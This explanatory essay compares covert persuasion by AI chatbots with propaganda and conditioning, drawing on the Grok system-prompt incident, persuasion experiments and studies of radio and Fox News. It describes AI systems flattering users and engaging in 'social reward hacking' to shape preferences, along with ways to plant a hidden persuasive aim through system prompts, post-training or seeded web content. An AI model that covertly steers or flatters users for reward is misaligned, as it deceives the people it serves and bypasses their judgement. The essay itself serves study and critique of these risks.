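# Covert persuasion and behaviour change by AI, compared with propaganda and conditioning

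## What covert persuasion is and how influence is measured

Covert persuasion is persuasion that hides its source, its purpose or the way it works. States, political parties and advertisers practised it long before chatbots existed. Older research on propaganda and on conditioning (the psychology of learned responses) is relevant to it. Covert persuasion by AI has drawn attention because a few companies run the chatbots that much of the public consults, and each company gives its chatbot instructions that users normally do not see.

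One such instruction came to light in May 2025. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on Musk's social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an xAI employee changed its instructions, and Grok began bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies. Newsday (2025) reported exchanges about video games and about a streaming service going back to its old name. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary and got a reply about the claim. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck got one too, after posting a photo from a dog show. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and began publishing Grok's instructions.

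Whatever the employee wanted, the instruction failed conspicuously as a way to steer users. Golbeck inferred from the near-identical replies that someone had hard-coded the answer and made a mistake that caused it to appear far too often. If the instruction had taken effect only when users asked about South Africa, nobody outside xAI might have noticed. People worry about this less visible kind of influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, start from the Grok episode and point out that a chatbot could do the same thing subtly, by favouring some sources or arguments over others.

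### Persuasion, manipulation, propaganda, conditioning

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, particularly by giving reasons the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Simon (2026) makes roughly this distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* and adds that people often conflate the two.

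Researchers define persuasion differently. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the term for both rational persuasion and manipulation, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) follows them. In *Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) define it more broadly, as any message, informative or not, from a sender who might have an interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. They exclude only things like payment and coercion. A finding that "AI persuades" may therefore concern rational argument, manipulation or, probably most often, a mixture. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence while shaming the client's body.

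Hidden influence and manipulation overlap but are not the same. Several philosophers have defined manipulation as hidden influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists counterexamples: a teenager nagging for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what the other person wants. Influence can also be hidden without clearly being manipulative, and this case matters more for chatbots. For example, a chatbot might give users accurate arguments for a policy while concealing that its owner ordered it to. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output as exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, so accurate arguments might not qualify. They would qualify under the account in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), where the undisclosed objective is what makes influence manipulative. "Covert"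 is the safer word for such a case because it doesn't imply a judgment about the quality of the arguments.

Propaganda is organised communication by a state, party or other body to move a mass audience towards its aims. Jowett and O'Donnell (2015), in *Propaganda & Persuasion*, call it a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior". Central to their definition is that the response serves the propagandist's intent, and not necessarily the audience's. Propaganda need not be secret or false. They classify John Ford's wartime film *The Battle of Midway* as propaganda, although everyone knew who had made it and it told no lies. Whether a private chat can be propaganda is less clear. The French theorist Jacques Ellul's definition, reproduced in the University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?*, requires an organised group acting on a mass of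 individuals. One conversation hardly fits that definition, but a million conversations under a single instruction come much closer, even if no two users read the same words.

Conditioning is learning from paired events or from the consequences of one's own actions. In classical conditioning, for example, a dog salivates at a sound that has regularly come before food. In operant conditioning, a pigeon might peck a key because pecking has brought grain. Conditioning needs no message or reasons, though the timing of rewards matters. People often imagine it as a way to control others without their knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among such methods of control, with hypnosis and subliminal advertising, and calls popular accounts of their power "almost certainly wildly exaggerated".

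### Source, purpose and mechanism

A persuader can conceal who is speaking. The Media Manipulation Casebook sets out three labels long used in the study of propaganda. White propaganda has a clear source, grey propaganda has an unclear one, and black propaganda disguises its origin, often by posing as the group it hopes to discredit. A company that invents a grassroots campaign to promote its own product is also hiding the source.

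A persuader can also be open about who they are but conceal what they want. For example, a shop's chatbot might help a customer choose a laptop while following instructions to favour whichever model earns the shop most. The customer knows the chatbot belongs to the shop but cannot see its instructions. Similarly, in May 2025, Grok's users could see that the account was Grok's but not the instruction behind its replies.

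Finally, people can fail to notice how they are being influenced even when they know who is speaking and what the speaker wants. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when the surgeon gives a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. A patient may know that the surgeon favours operating and still not realise that the wording helped sway the decision.

The term "covert" is imprecise on its own, because influence can be hidden in some respects and open in others. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the most dangerous manipulation as the kind whose targets do not fully realise "how or why" their judgement is shifting. A target may know one of these without the other. A label that reads "you are talking to an AI" reveals the source of the influence, but not how it works or why it is being used.

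### Where a persuasive aim could enter a chatbot

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. In pre-training, they run the model over a very large body of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, they shape how the model behaves by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer and penalising the rest. The company then builds a product around the model, with a chat window, web access and filters, and adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that goes in before whatever the user types.

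The system prompt is the easiest place to insert an aim, since it is ordinary text that one employee can change, but it controls the model imprecisely. An expert in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), commenting on a later Grok failure, said that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still only predicting the next word. That may be how an instruction about one political topic ended up in conversations about baseball. Outsiders can at least read a system prompt, provided the company publishes all of it. In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for that later failure did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

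Post-training costs more and takes longer than writing a system prompt, but it puts the slant into the model's weights, so there is no written instruction for anyone to find. Velez and colleagues used only a system prompt in their test, and they acknowledge that a company that used post-training might achieve more.

Outsiders usually cannot change either, but they can plant material where a chatbot will pick it up, for instance on web pages it searches. Velez and colleagues mention a growing concern about political actors doing this. InternetUA (2026) reported that in August 2026 users of X got Grok to repeat claims they had placed in their own profiles. In such cases the outsiders are the persuaders, and the company may find out only after others do.

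### How researchers measure an effect

Nearly every figure in this field comes from comparing people who got a message (the treated group) with similar people who did not (the control group), ideally with people assigned to the groups at random. The simplest measure is the percentage-point effect, which is the treated group's percentage minus the control group's. If 42% of the treated group back a policy and 40% of the control group do, the effect is 2 percentage points, or a relative rise of 5%, which sounds larger. Researchers use the same term for the average shift on a 0–100 attitude scale, but that shift does not show how many people changed sides. An average shift of ten points might change many votes or none, depending on how many people started near the middle.

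Because studies use different scales, many report a standardised effect, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Velez and colleagues give one result in several units. They had a chatbot argue openly, in a single conversation, against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Opinion moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 of a point on their five-point scale. When they treated one of their questions as an imaginary referendum and counted neutral answers as votes against, the shift was 21 percentage points. The referendum figure looks much larger partly because a small move between neutral and mild support counts as a whole vote.

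Some people assigned to receive a message never see it. In their main test, the same researchers gave some participants a chatbot that slipped in arguments about basic income over eight weeks without disclosing it. The main reported effect, 0.034 standard deviations, is an average over everyone in that group, including those who never encountered the topic. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. A regulator would want this number because it estimates the overall effect of deploying such a chatbot.

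To estimate how the arguments affected people who encountered them, the researchers divided the effect of assignment by the resulting increase in exposure. Assignment raised the share of people who received at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 0.068. Directly comparing participants who encountered the arguments with those who did not would confuse the arguments' effect with existing differences between the groups, because people who chat about money and jobs differ from people who don't. The estimate assumes that assignment affected opinions only through those arguments and that it made nobody less likely to encounter them.

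The persuasion rate goes one step further and also allows for people who agreed already. It is the share of people reached, and not already convinced, whom a message changes. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

where yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do the thing in question, eT and eC are the shares who got the message, and y0 is the share who would have done it with no message at all.

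In a hypothetical campaign, exposure is 50 percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the control group, votes for the party are 2 points higher, and 40% of people were not already convinced. The persuasion rate is 0.02 / (0.50 × 0.40) = 0.10, or 10%. For every 100 people in the treatment group, the campaign reached an extra 50, of whom 20 were not already convinced, and it persuaded 2 of those 20.

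The adjustment can change which of two results looks larger. In a study from 1926, a card reminding people to register to vote raised registration from 33% to 42%, a persuasion rate of 13.4%. Canvassers in New Haven in 1998 raised turnout by only 2.4 points, but they reached just 27% of the households on their list, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate at 15.6%.

A persuasion rate can mislead when its denominator is small. The two economists construct a case in which a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point has a persuasion rate of 50%, because few people received it and most would have voted anyway. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* also defines a strictly causal rate, the chance that a person acts with the message given that they would not have acted without it, and shows that the usual formula often overstates it. Persuasion rates are probably best used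 for rough comparisons between campaigns.

### From reach to action

To influence someone, a message must reach them, hold their attention and win some acceptance. The change must then persist, and the person must act on it. Jowett and O'Donnell quote the political scientist Terence Qualter, who wrote in 1962 that propaganda must be "seen, remembered, understood, and acted upon". Grok's replies about South Africa reached many people and got plenty of attention, but that attention went to the fact that someone had tampered with Grok.

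Losses at each stage multiply. If a message reaches half of a population, half of those people pay attention, a tenth of those change their minds, half of these still hold the new view a month later, and half of the remainder act on it, then about six people in a thousand end up acting. In practice, the stages are not independent. Velez and colleagues suspect that the people most likely to bring up politics with a chatbot are the politically engaged, whose views tend to be the hardest to shift, so high reach and high acceptance may seldom occur together.

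Much apparent disagreement about AI persuasion comes from studies that measure different parts of this chain. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to sit through a conversation and ask their opinion immediately afterwards. This ensures reach and most of attention, so the experiment mainly measures acceptance. In the eight-week test, four in ten of the people assigned to hidden persuasion never encountered the topic. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and considers it difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change an opinion they already hold.

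Testing whether an effect persists requires a second measurement, which costs money. Velez and colleagues took one in a side experiment in which a chatbot spoke favourably of social media to people the researchers had paid to discuss it. The effect shrank from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 after three weeks. Measuring action is harder still, since choosing a side in an imaginary referendum is not the same as voting. DellaVigna and Gentzkow largely excluded self-reported attitudes from their review in favour of purchases, donations and turnout, so their persuasion rates cannot be compared directly with the opinion shifts from chatbot experiments.

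Conditioning does not fit the chain neatly, because it can skip acceptance. A person can form a habit without changing their opinions. An attitude questionnaire would then show no effect, so researchers would have to measure behaviour to detect one.

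## Four views of what AI adds to persuasion

Researchers who study AI persuasion broadly agree that, in experiments, a chatbot that argues with paid volunteers shifts their opinions somewhat, and that the best models now do this better than skilled humans. They disagree about what follows outside the laboratory. Some people expect a new kind of power over public opinion, while others expect very little to change. A third group thinks argument is the wrong thing to watch, and a fourth thinks the influence is mostly harmless so long as the system is honest.

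### Skilled persuasion becomes cheap

In an October 2023 post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence (quoted in Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). He gave no reasons in the post, but Burtell and Woodside (2023) had made a fuller case a few months earlier in *Artificial Influence*.

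One view is that AI can overcome the limits of human persuaders. A canvasser gets tired, runs out of patience and can talk to only one household at a time. An AI system can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will work best, like a politician with a team of speechwriters for every sentence. It can also choose when to intervene. A doctor who encourages a patient to exercise may not see them again for months, but an AI system can check in as often as is useful and adjust its approach using what worked on every other patient.

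Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* extends the point about practice by suggesting that some ways of persuading people may work only after a lot of refinement on a particular kind of target, and that no human has enough conversations to refine them. If so, the record of human persuaders is a poor guide to what is possible.

Burtell and Woodside infer that persuasive power will move towards whoever has money, data and AI expertise. A campaign would no longer need volunteers, and it could speak to millions of people directly instead of waiting for supporters to convince their friends, so opinion might change much faster. They imagine someone messaging a virtual romantic partner after watching a political debate. The chatbot asks what the person thought, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate. In their worst case, what most people believe comes to depend on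 the few who run such systems, or on the systems' own incentives.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on crowds than on conversations. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to how people respond, and need little human supervision. The argument depends on people treating agreement among strangers as evidence, which is usually reasonable, but only if the strangers formed their opinions independently. A swarm could therefore shift opinion without winning arguments, by making a view look popular across groups that normally disagree.

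Schroeder and colleagues concede that the best-known human-run precedent had little effect. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a covert campaign on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to cost, pace and the small number of things human operators can try. Such campaigns might equally be ineffective whether people or AI do the posting, and the 2016 result is consistent with both explanations. They call their claims conditional and say much depends on whether platforms keep rewarding engagement over authenticity.

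Part of Altman's forecast has come true. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat professional canvassers and champion debaters in text conversations. They attribute the advantage to delivering a lot of information quickly, a narrower explanation than Burtell and Woodside's. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI held to human speed and message length. This supports the point about speed, but a single short conversation doesn't really test tirelessness or practice on millions of targets.

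Burtell and Woodside also gave reasons why AI might persuade less well than people do. It has no body or first-hand experience, many people distrust it, and pressure to conform may not work in a private chat with a machine. The strongest evidence against their view would be motivated campaigns and governments using AI tools for years without moving opinion. Because the tools are already cheap and widely available, such failures would make it harder to argue that the technology needs more time.

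### People are hard to reach and hard to move

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) was an early argument for the opposite view. It is about false and misleading content, but most of its reasoning applies to persuasion generally. Misinformation already costs almost nothing to produce, and there is far more of it online than anyone reads. The average internet user sees very little of it, because a small number of people who seek it out account for most of the consumption. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) adds to this surplus but does not give people more time to read it.

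They apply similar reasoning to quality. AI can make reliable news more appealing too, and people consume much more reliable news than misinformation. They estimate that AI would have to improve the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news for misinformation to gain more overall.

Cost estimates also support this view. Simon cites work by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest for a technology that can write an argument for a fraction of a cent, because most of the money still goes on reaching people.

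The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that people have evolved checks on what others tell them, known as epistemic vigilance, and that these checks lean towards rejecting new ideas. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Mercier on its podcast, summarises him as concluding that people are "much too hard rather than too easy to influence". Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that voters come to an election with loyalties and interests that one more message rarely outweighs. They acknowledge that repeating a claim makes it more believable in experiments, but say the effect disappears when people distrust the source.

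If this view is right, better models should make little difference to public opinion. Tadepalli tried to test this using the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans did about 90% of the spending. If the ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. I think this is a weak test of conversational AI, because the ads didn't converse with voters and a polling error of that size could easily hide a small effect.

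A campaign that used a chatbot to canvass voters by text message is a better example. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and only 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Conversations in most experiments are much shorter, so others who replied may also have read enough to be affected, but the total cannot exceed 1.7% of the voters targeted.

This case is weakest for chatbots that people open themselves. Nobody has to win their attention, because they have come with a question. In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that AI could form relationships with people and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". For their 20-to-100 estimate, they also assumed that people get their information from many competing sources, which is less true of someone who puts most of their questions to one chatbot.

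Mercier's own theory may imply that such a chatbot is an exception. According to a passage quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, changing people's existing views takes long-standing trust, proven expertise and sound arguments. A chatbot that has correctly answered someone's questions about tax forms and rashes for a year arguably has all of these. Maynard suggests in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) that the optimisation that makes chatbots useful may also give them characteristics that get past people's vigilance. A measurable shift in opinion among ordinary users, who had not agreed to listen to an argument, would be strong evidence that he is right and that attention is less of a barrier than Simon and Altay think.

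### Shaping behaviour without arguing

Both of those positions treat influence as something done through messages. Shoshana Zuboff, in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), argued that internet companies sell predictions of what people will do, and that the surest way to make a prediction come true is to steer people's behaviour. Zuboff compared this with the programme of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist most closely associated with operant conditioning.

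*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how something similar could happen without anyone planning it. Companies train many systems on people's reactions, such as clicks, watch time or approval. Under the paper's definition, a system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so raises the reward it gets in training. If what a recommender shows someone today changes what they want tomorrow, and that affects how much they click, the recommender has an incentive to change their preferences. For example, it might lead viewers into a long video series that they finish mainly because they have already put hours into it.

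The period over which a system pursues reward matters a great deal, because a recommender cannot get someone addicted with one video but might over hundreds. Carroll and colleagues add that a company could push a system towards addicting users even while training it only on the next click, if it keeps adjusting the system and retaining the versions that make the most money.

With chatbots, the reward often comes from human raters. A confident tone may win their approval even when the answer is wrong, and training then makes that tone more common. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, use the term "social reward hacking" for cases where an AI system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term reward at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Flattery is their main example.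 They think the problem may be worst when neither the company nor the user intends it, because nobody is looking for it.

Some companies have openly chosen such targets. Burtell and Woodside report that the makers of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session. In an in-house study, Xiaoice averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text conversations between humans.

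In this account, both the machine and the user learn from rewards. The machine certainly does, because its developers built it to, but there is much weaker evidence that the user learns in the way Skinner's pigeons did. Even if a system has an incentive to change people, it may not act on it or succeed. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, which suggests that recommenders had learned to favour them. They grant that supply and demand could also explain some of this.

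If conditioning is the right comparison, the effects should appear more in how long people stay, what they disclose and whom they stop consulting than in their stated opinions, and they should build up over weeks. Kirk and colleagues warn that single-session experiments may underestimate the influence of a sustained relationship. The effects should also depend on what a company rewards when it trains a chatbot. If people spent months with a chatbot trained to please them and ended up no different from people using one trained for accuracy, that would count against this view.

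There is no settled way to make that comparison. People change without AI, and many changes are for the better, so researchers have to estimate how a person would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues conclude only that they "cannot rule out" that systems learn to manipulate people unintentionally. That is a reason to investigate, but it also makes the view hard to confirm or refute.

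### Mostly argument, so honesty matters most

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and that the reduction lasted two months. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, notes that this was a much larger effect than earlier attempts to change such beliefs had achieved. The finding suggests that people with supposedly fixed ideas will respond to evidence when someone presents it patiently.

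The hopeful view is that AI persuades people mainly by giving them information. Simon reports that in two large research projects, the most persuasive conversations contained more facts and evidence. A user can check a factual claim and reject it, and may learn something from the conversation. On this view, AI persuasion is closer to good teaching than to hypnosis, and we should worry about who chooses the information and whether it is true.

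Costello has also helped to supply evidence against the idea that truth has a natural advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), a group that again includes Pennycook and Rand, asked whether bad actors could use the same persuasive power and found, in the words of their title, that *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Accurate arguments are therefore not the only ones that work, and the remaining claim is that AI argument can inform people if someone makes the system stick to the truth.

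In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford expects some self-correction, because people will trust models less if the models often state invented facts. That seems plausible for a chatbot that is wrong about everything. But a chatbot that was accurate on every subject except one would probably keep its users' trust, and it could mislead them on that subject by mentioning only true facts that favoured one side.

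### DeliberationBench

If some influence is good, researchers need a way to tell it from bad influence. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing AI conversations with deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People might agree that this process is a fair way to change opinions even if they disagree about which way opinions should change.

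Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each one a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The models had no instructions to persuade. Three quarters of the participants discussed the policy topic with their model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

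About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for questions on US politics, and 1.30 for questions on AI policy. These figures measure movement in either direction between two surveys of the same person, so they are not comparable with the differences between treated and control groups that most persuasion studies report. More importantly, average opinion tended to move the same way as it had in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for both sets of questions, and the researchers found no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much better than others.

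The results differed on polarisation. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls but stayed about the same after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might explain this, though they did not test it. A deliberative poll also puts people in a room with others who disagree with them, whereas a chatbot is a single conversation partner.

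DeliberationBench describes its standard as procedural, but it compares where opinions end up, not how they got there, and it acknowledges that the mechanisms may differ. This limits its use against covert persuasion. A company's chatbot could serve a hidden aim and still score well if that aim happened to agree with the poll results. The benchmark would also miss a slant on any issue with no recent poll, and the researchers had to leave out immigration because the relevant facts had changed. The briefing materials reflect somebody's choices, and all the participants were American. DeliberationBench is probably more useful for noticing when a new model starts to push opinion somewhere unexpected than for certifying that a model's influence is good.

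### Where the views are compatible

The four views are not rival camps, since some researchers have worked on more than one of them. Pennycook and Rand co-wrote both the warning about swarms and the research on conspiracy beliefs. Luke Hewitt and Hannah Rose Kirk both worked on the study in which AI beat expert humans. Hewitt also worked on DeliberationBench, and Kirk led the paper on human–AI relationships.

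The four views often concern different steps between a message and an action. Burtell and Woodside focus mainly on what happens once someone is listening, while Simon and Altay focus on how seldom people listen. Tadepalli accepts that AI out-argues experts in experiments but sees no effect in elections. Linch similarly rates current systems above professionals in contrived tests, but somewhere between an average person and an average professional in persuasion broadly defined. AI could also inform people about policy while training them to spend too long talking to it.

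The views disagree mainly about what will happen as AI use grows. Schroeder and colleagues expect cheap, adaptive campaigns to succeed where human-run ones failed, while Simon and Altay expect them to fail for the same reasons the human-run ones did. Someone who thinks chatbots persuade through facts should expect a dishonest one to lose influence once users can check its claims, but someone who thinks they persuade through habit and attachment should expect checking to make little difference.

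### The questions that divide them

- Do people pay attention to an AI's arguments when nobody is paying them to, and does it matter whether they opened the conversation themselves?
- Does an argument from a chatbot work better or worse when the user doesn't know that someone has given it an aim?
- How long do changes of opinion last, and how often do they lead someone to vote, buy or donate differently?
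- Does an AI system become much more persuasive when it knows facts about the person it is talking to?
- Can thousands of fake accounts change what people believe by appearing to agree with each other, or do they mostly go unread?
- Do months with a system that learns from users' approval change people's behaviour beyond how it would have changed anyway?
- Are false or one-sided claims as persuasive as accurate ones when an AI makes the case, and do people notice in time to stop trusting it?

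## What propaganda has measurably achieved

Most of the well-known theories of propaganda are older than any reliable measurement of its effects. Harold Lasswell, Walter Lippmann and Edward Bernays all largely assumed that it was powerful. After the First World War, Lasswell, an American political scientist, defined propaganda as the management of collective attitudes through "significant symbols". Lippmann, a journalist, worried in 1922 that citizens must form opinions about things they can't observe, and so depend on whoever describes those things to them. Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, was more optimistic, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow summarise his 1928 defence of propaganda as the claim that even distorted messages are often informative.

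Jacques Ellul argued in 1962 that modern propaganda aims mainly to get people to act, rather than to change their opinions, and that people then adjust their beliefs to justify what they have done. He thought propaganda also had to be continuous and use every available medium, so a short campaign should achieve little.

The first systematic measurements found little support for the belief that propaganda is powerful. In the 1940s, Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues followed American voters through presidential campaigns. After months of political messages, most people held their original views more firmly. Few switched parties, and those who had seen more of the campaign were, if anything, less likely to switch. The idea that mass communication has "minimal effects" then dominated research for decades. A weakness of these studies was that people chose how much of the campaign to follow. Researchers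 have since looked for cases where an experimenter, or an arbitrary factor such as terrain, determined who got the message.

### The Soviet AIDS rumour

Covert propaganda seldom provides such a case. In July 1983 *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper with Soviet backing, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from an American scientist, claiming that the Pentagon had created AIDS as a weapon. A Soviet weekly repeated the story in 1985, citing *Patriot*, and an East German biophysicist later supplied a scientific-looking argument for it. This was black propaganda, because it disguised its origin. By 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries. In 1992 the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service acknowledged the Soviet role.

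The rumour spread widely, but nobody knows how many people it convinced. In a 2005 survey by researchers at RAND and Oregon State University, nearly half of the African Americans questioned said that HIV was man-made. Some may have got the idea indirectly from the KGB. They also had reasons for suspicion unrelated to the Soviet Union, since American government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades. The rumour's effect can't be separated from these other causes because there was no comparable group that it couldn't have reached.

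### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, called radio "the most important instrument of mass influence that exists anywhere". Radio is also one of the easier media to study, because distance and terrain block signals in some places and not others.

Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) used differences in radio reception to study Germany before and after Hitler took power. From 1929 the radio carried political news that favoured the democratic government, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could receive it. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the broadcasts turned pro-Nazi. By the election of 5 March, the effect had reversed. Radio later helped the party recruit members. It also led people to denounce Jews to the authorities and write antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*, but mainly where antisemitism had long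 been strong. Danning (2018) points out in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that radio had the opposite effect where antisemitism had historically been weak.

The most disputed study of this kind concerns the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which Hutu extremists and the people they mobilised killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Extremists had founded a popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the year before, and its broadcasters called for the extermination of the Tutsi. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) calculated how much of each village could receive RTLM, for 1,065 villages, and compared this with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence there. Rwanda is so hilly that villages in the same district often had very different reception. The analysis allowed for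 altitude and distance from the transmitters.

Where coverage was one standard deviation higher, 12–13% more people took part in the violence. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to the station. Reception of another station, which did not call for killing, had no such effect. Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours had better reception. This indirect effect accounts for 16,000 participants in militia violence, compared with 6,000 for the direct effect. One plausible explanation is that the broadcasts influenced a few local leaders, who then recruited people face to face.

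Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, doubts that the radio station RTLM drove the Rwandan genocide. People killed Tutsi all over the country, including in places the signal probably didn't reach, and the dates when violence began did not clearly match any of four guesses at the station's range. An international tribunal listed about ten cases in which attacks followed the broadcast of a name or place, but even 200 such cases would have been a small share of all the attacks. Straus concludes that the broadcasts had a "marginal but real impact".

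Straus had poor data on the station's range. He cites trial testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was the weaker of the station's two, but according to specifications Yanagizawa-Drott obtained from the government, it was ten times as powerful as the one in the capital. This weakens Straus's argument about range more than his argument about timing.

Danning objects that people who could receive the broadcasts did not necessarily listen to them. In the median village, only a tenth of the area could receive a signal. Adding reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model also did not help it predict violence in villages left out of the analysis. Danning worked for an American free-speech organisation with an obvious interest in the question, but the point about listening is fair because nobody has audience figures for individual villages. The prediction test is weaker evidence against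 an effect, because a modest effect can be real and still add little to a prediction when violence varies for many other reasons. Random errors in measuring the audience would also tend to hide an effect rather than create one. The 10% figure is probably best treated as a rough estimate, with the other 90% of participation due to other causes.

It also isn't clear how much of this was persuasion. The broadcasters said the government would not punish people for killing Tutsi or taking their property. They also threatened Hutu who refused to take part, and militias and soldiers did kill thousands of moderate Hutu. A listener could have joined in from greed or fear without believing in a Tutsi conspiracy.

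### Fox News and persuasion rates

American cable television is a less extreme case. Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies added Fox News in only some towns, for reasons that had little to do with local politics. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News effect*, found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in presidential elections in the towns that got the channel. The gain was small partly because few people watched. Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience is measured. The baseline estimate in a companion chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, is 4–8%.

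Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used different data and found that Fox had an effect of about the same size on the 2000 election. They also found that the effect had grown by 2008, as the channel gained viewers and became more conservative. They estimate that Fox would have attracted the most viewers with a much more centrist slant, so it was apparently not just responding to demand.

Persuasion rates adjust for how many people a message reached and how many already agreed with it, so they allow a rough comparison between propaganda and other kinds of message. The figures below come from the review by DellaVigna and Gentzkow. They adjust the calculation for vote shares because a message can change whether people vote as well as whom they vote for.

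| Message | Outcome | Difference between groups, in points | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door fundraising for a university centre, 2004 | Gave money | 10.8 | 29.7% |
| Free ten-week subscription to the *Washington Post*, 2005 | Said they had voted Democratic | 11.2 | 19.5% |
| Fox News on local cable, 1996–2000 | Voted Republican | 0.4 | 11.6% |
| Door-to-door canvassing in six cities, 2001 | Voted | 2.4 | 11.5% |
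| Independent television channel in Russia, 1999 | Voted for anti-government parties | 6.3 | 7.7% |
| Unexpected newspaper endorsement of Al Gore, 2000 | Supported Gore | 3.1 | 6.5% |
| Expected newspaper endorsement of Al Gore, 2000 | Supported Gore | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| Mailed reminders to vote, New Haven, 1998 | Voted | 0.6 | 1.0% |

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. The newspaper experiment had only about 1,000 participants and relied on their own reports of how they voted. A free subscription to the right-leaning *Washington Times* also moved people towards the Democrat, though the effect was not statistically significant, so the *Post*'s slant may not explain its result. The highest rate is for small donations to someone at the door, which people may make without changing their opinions.

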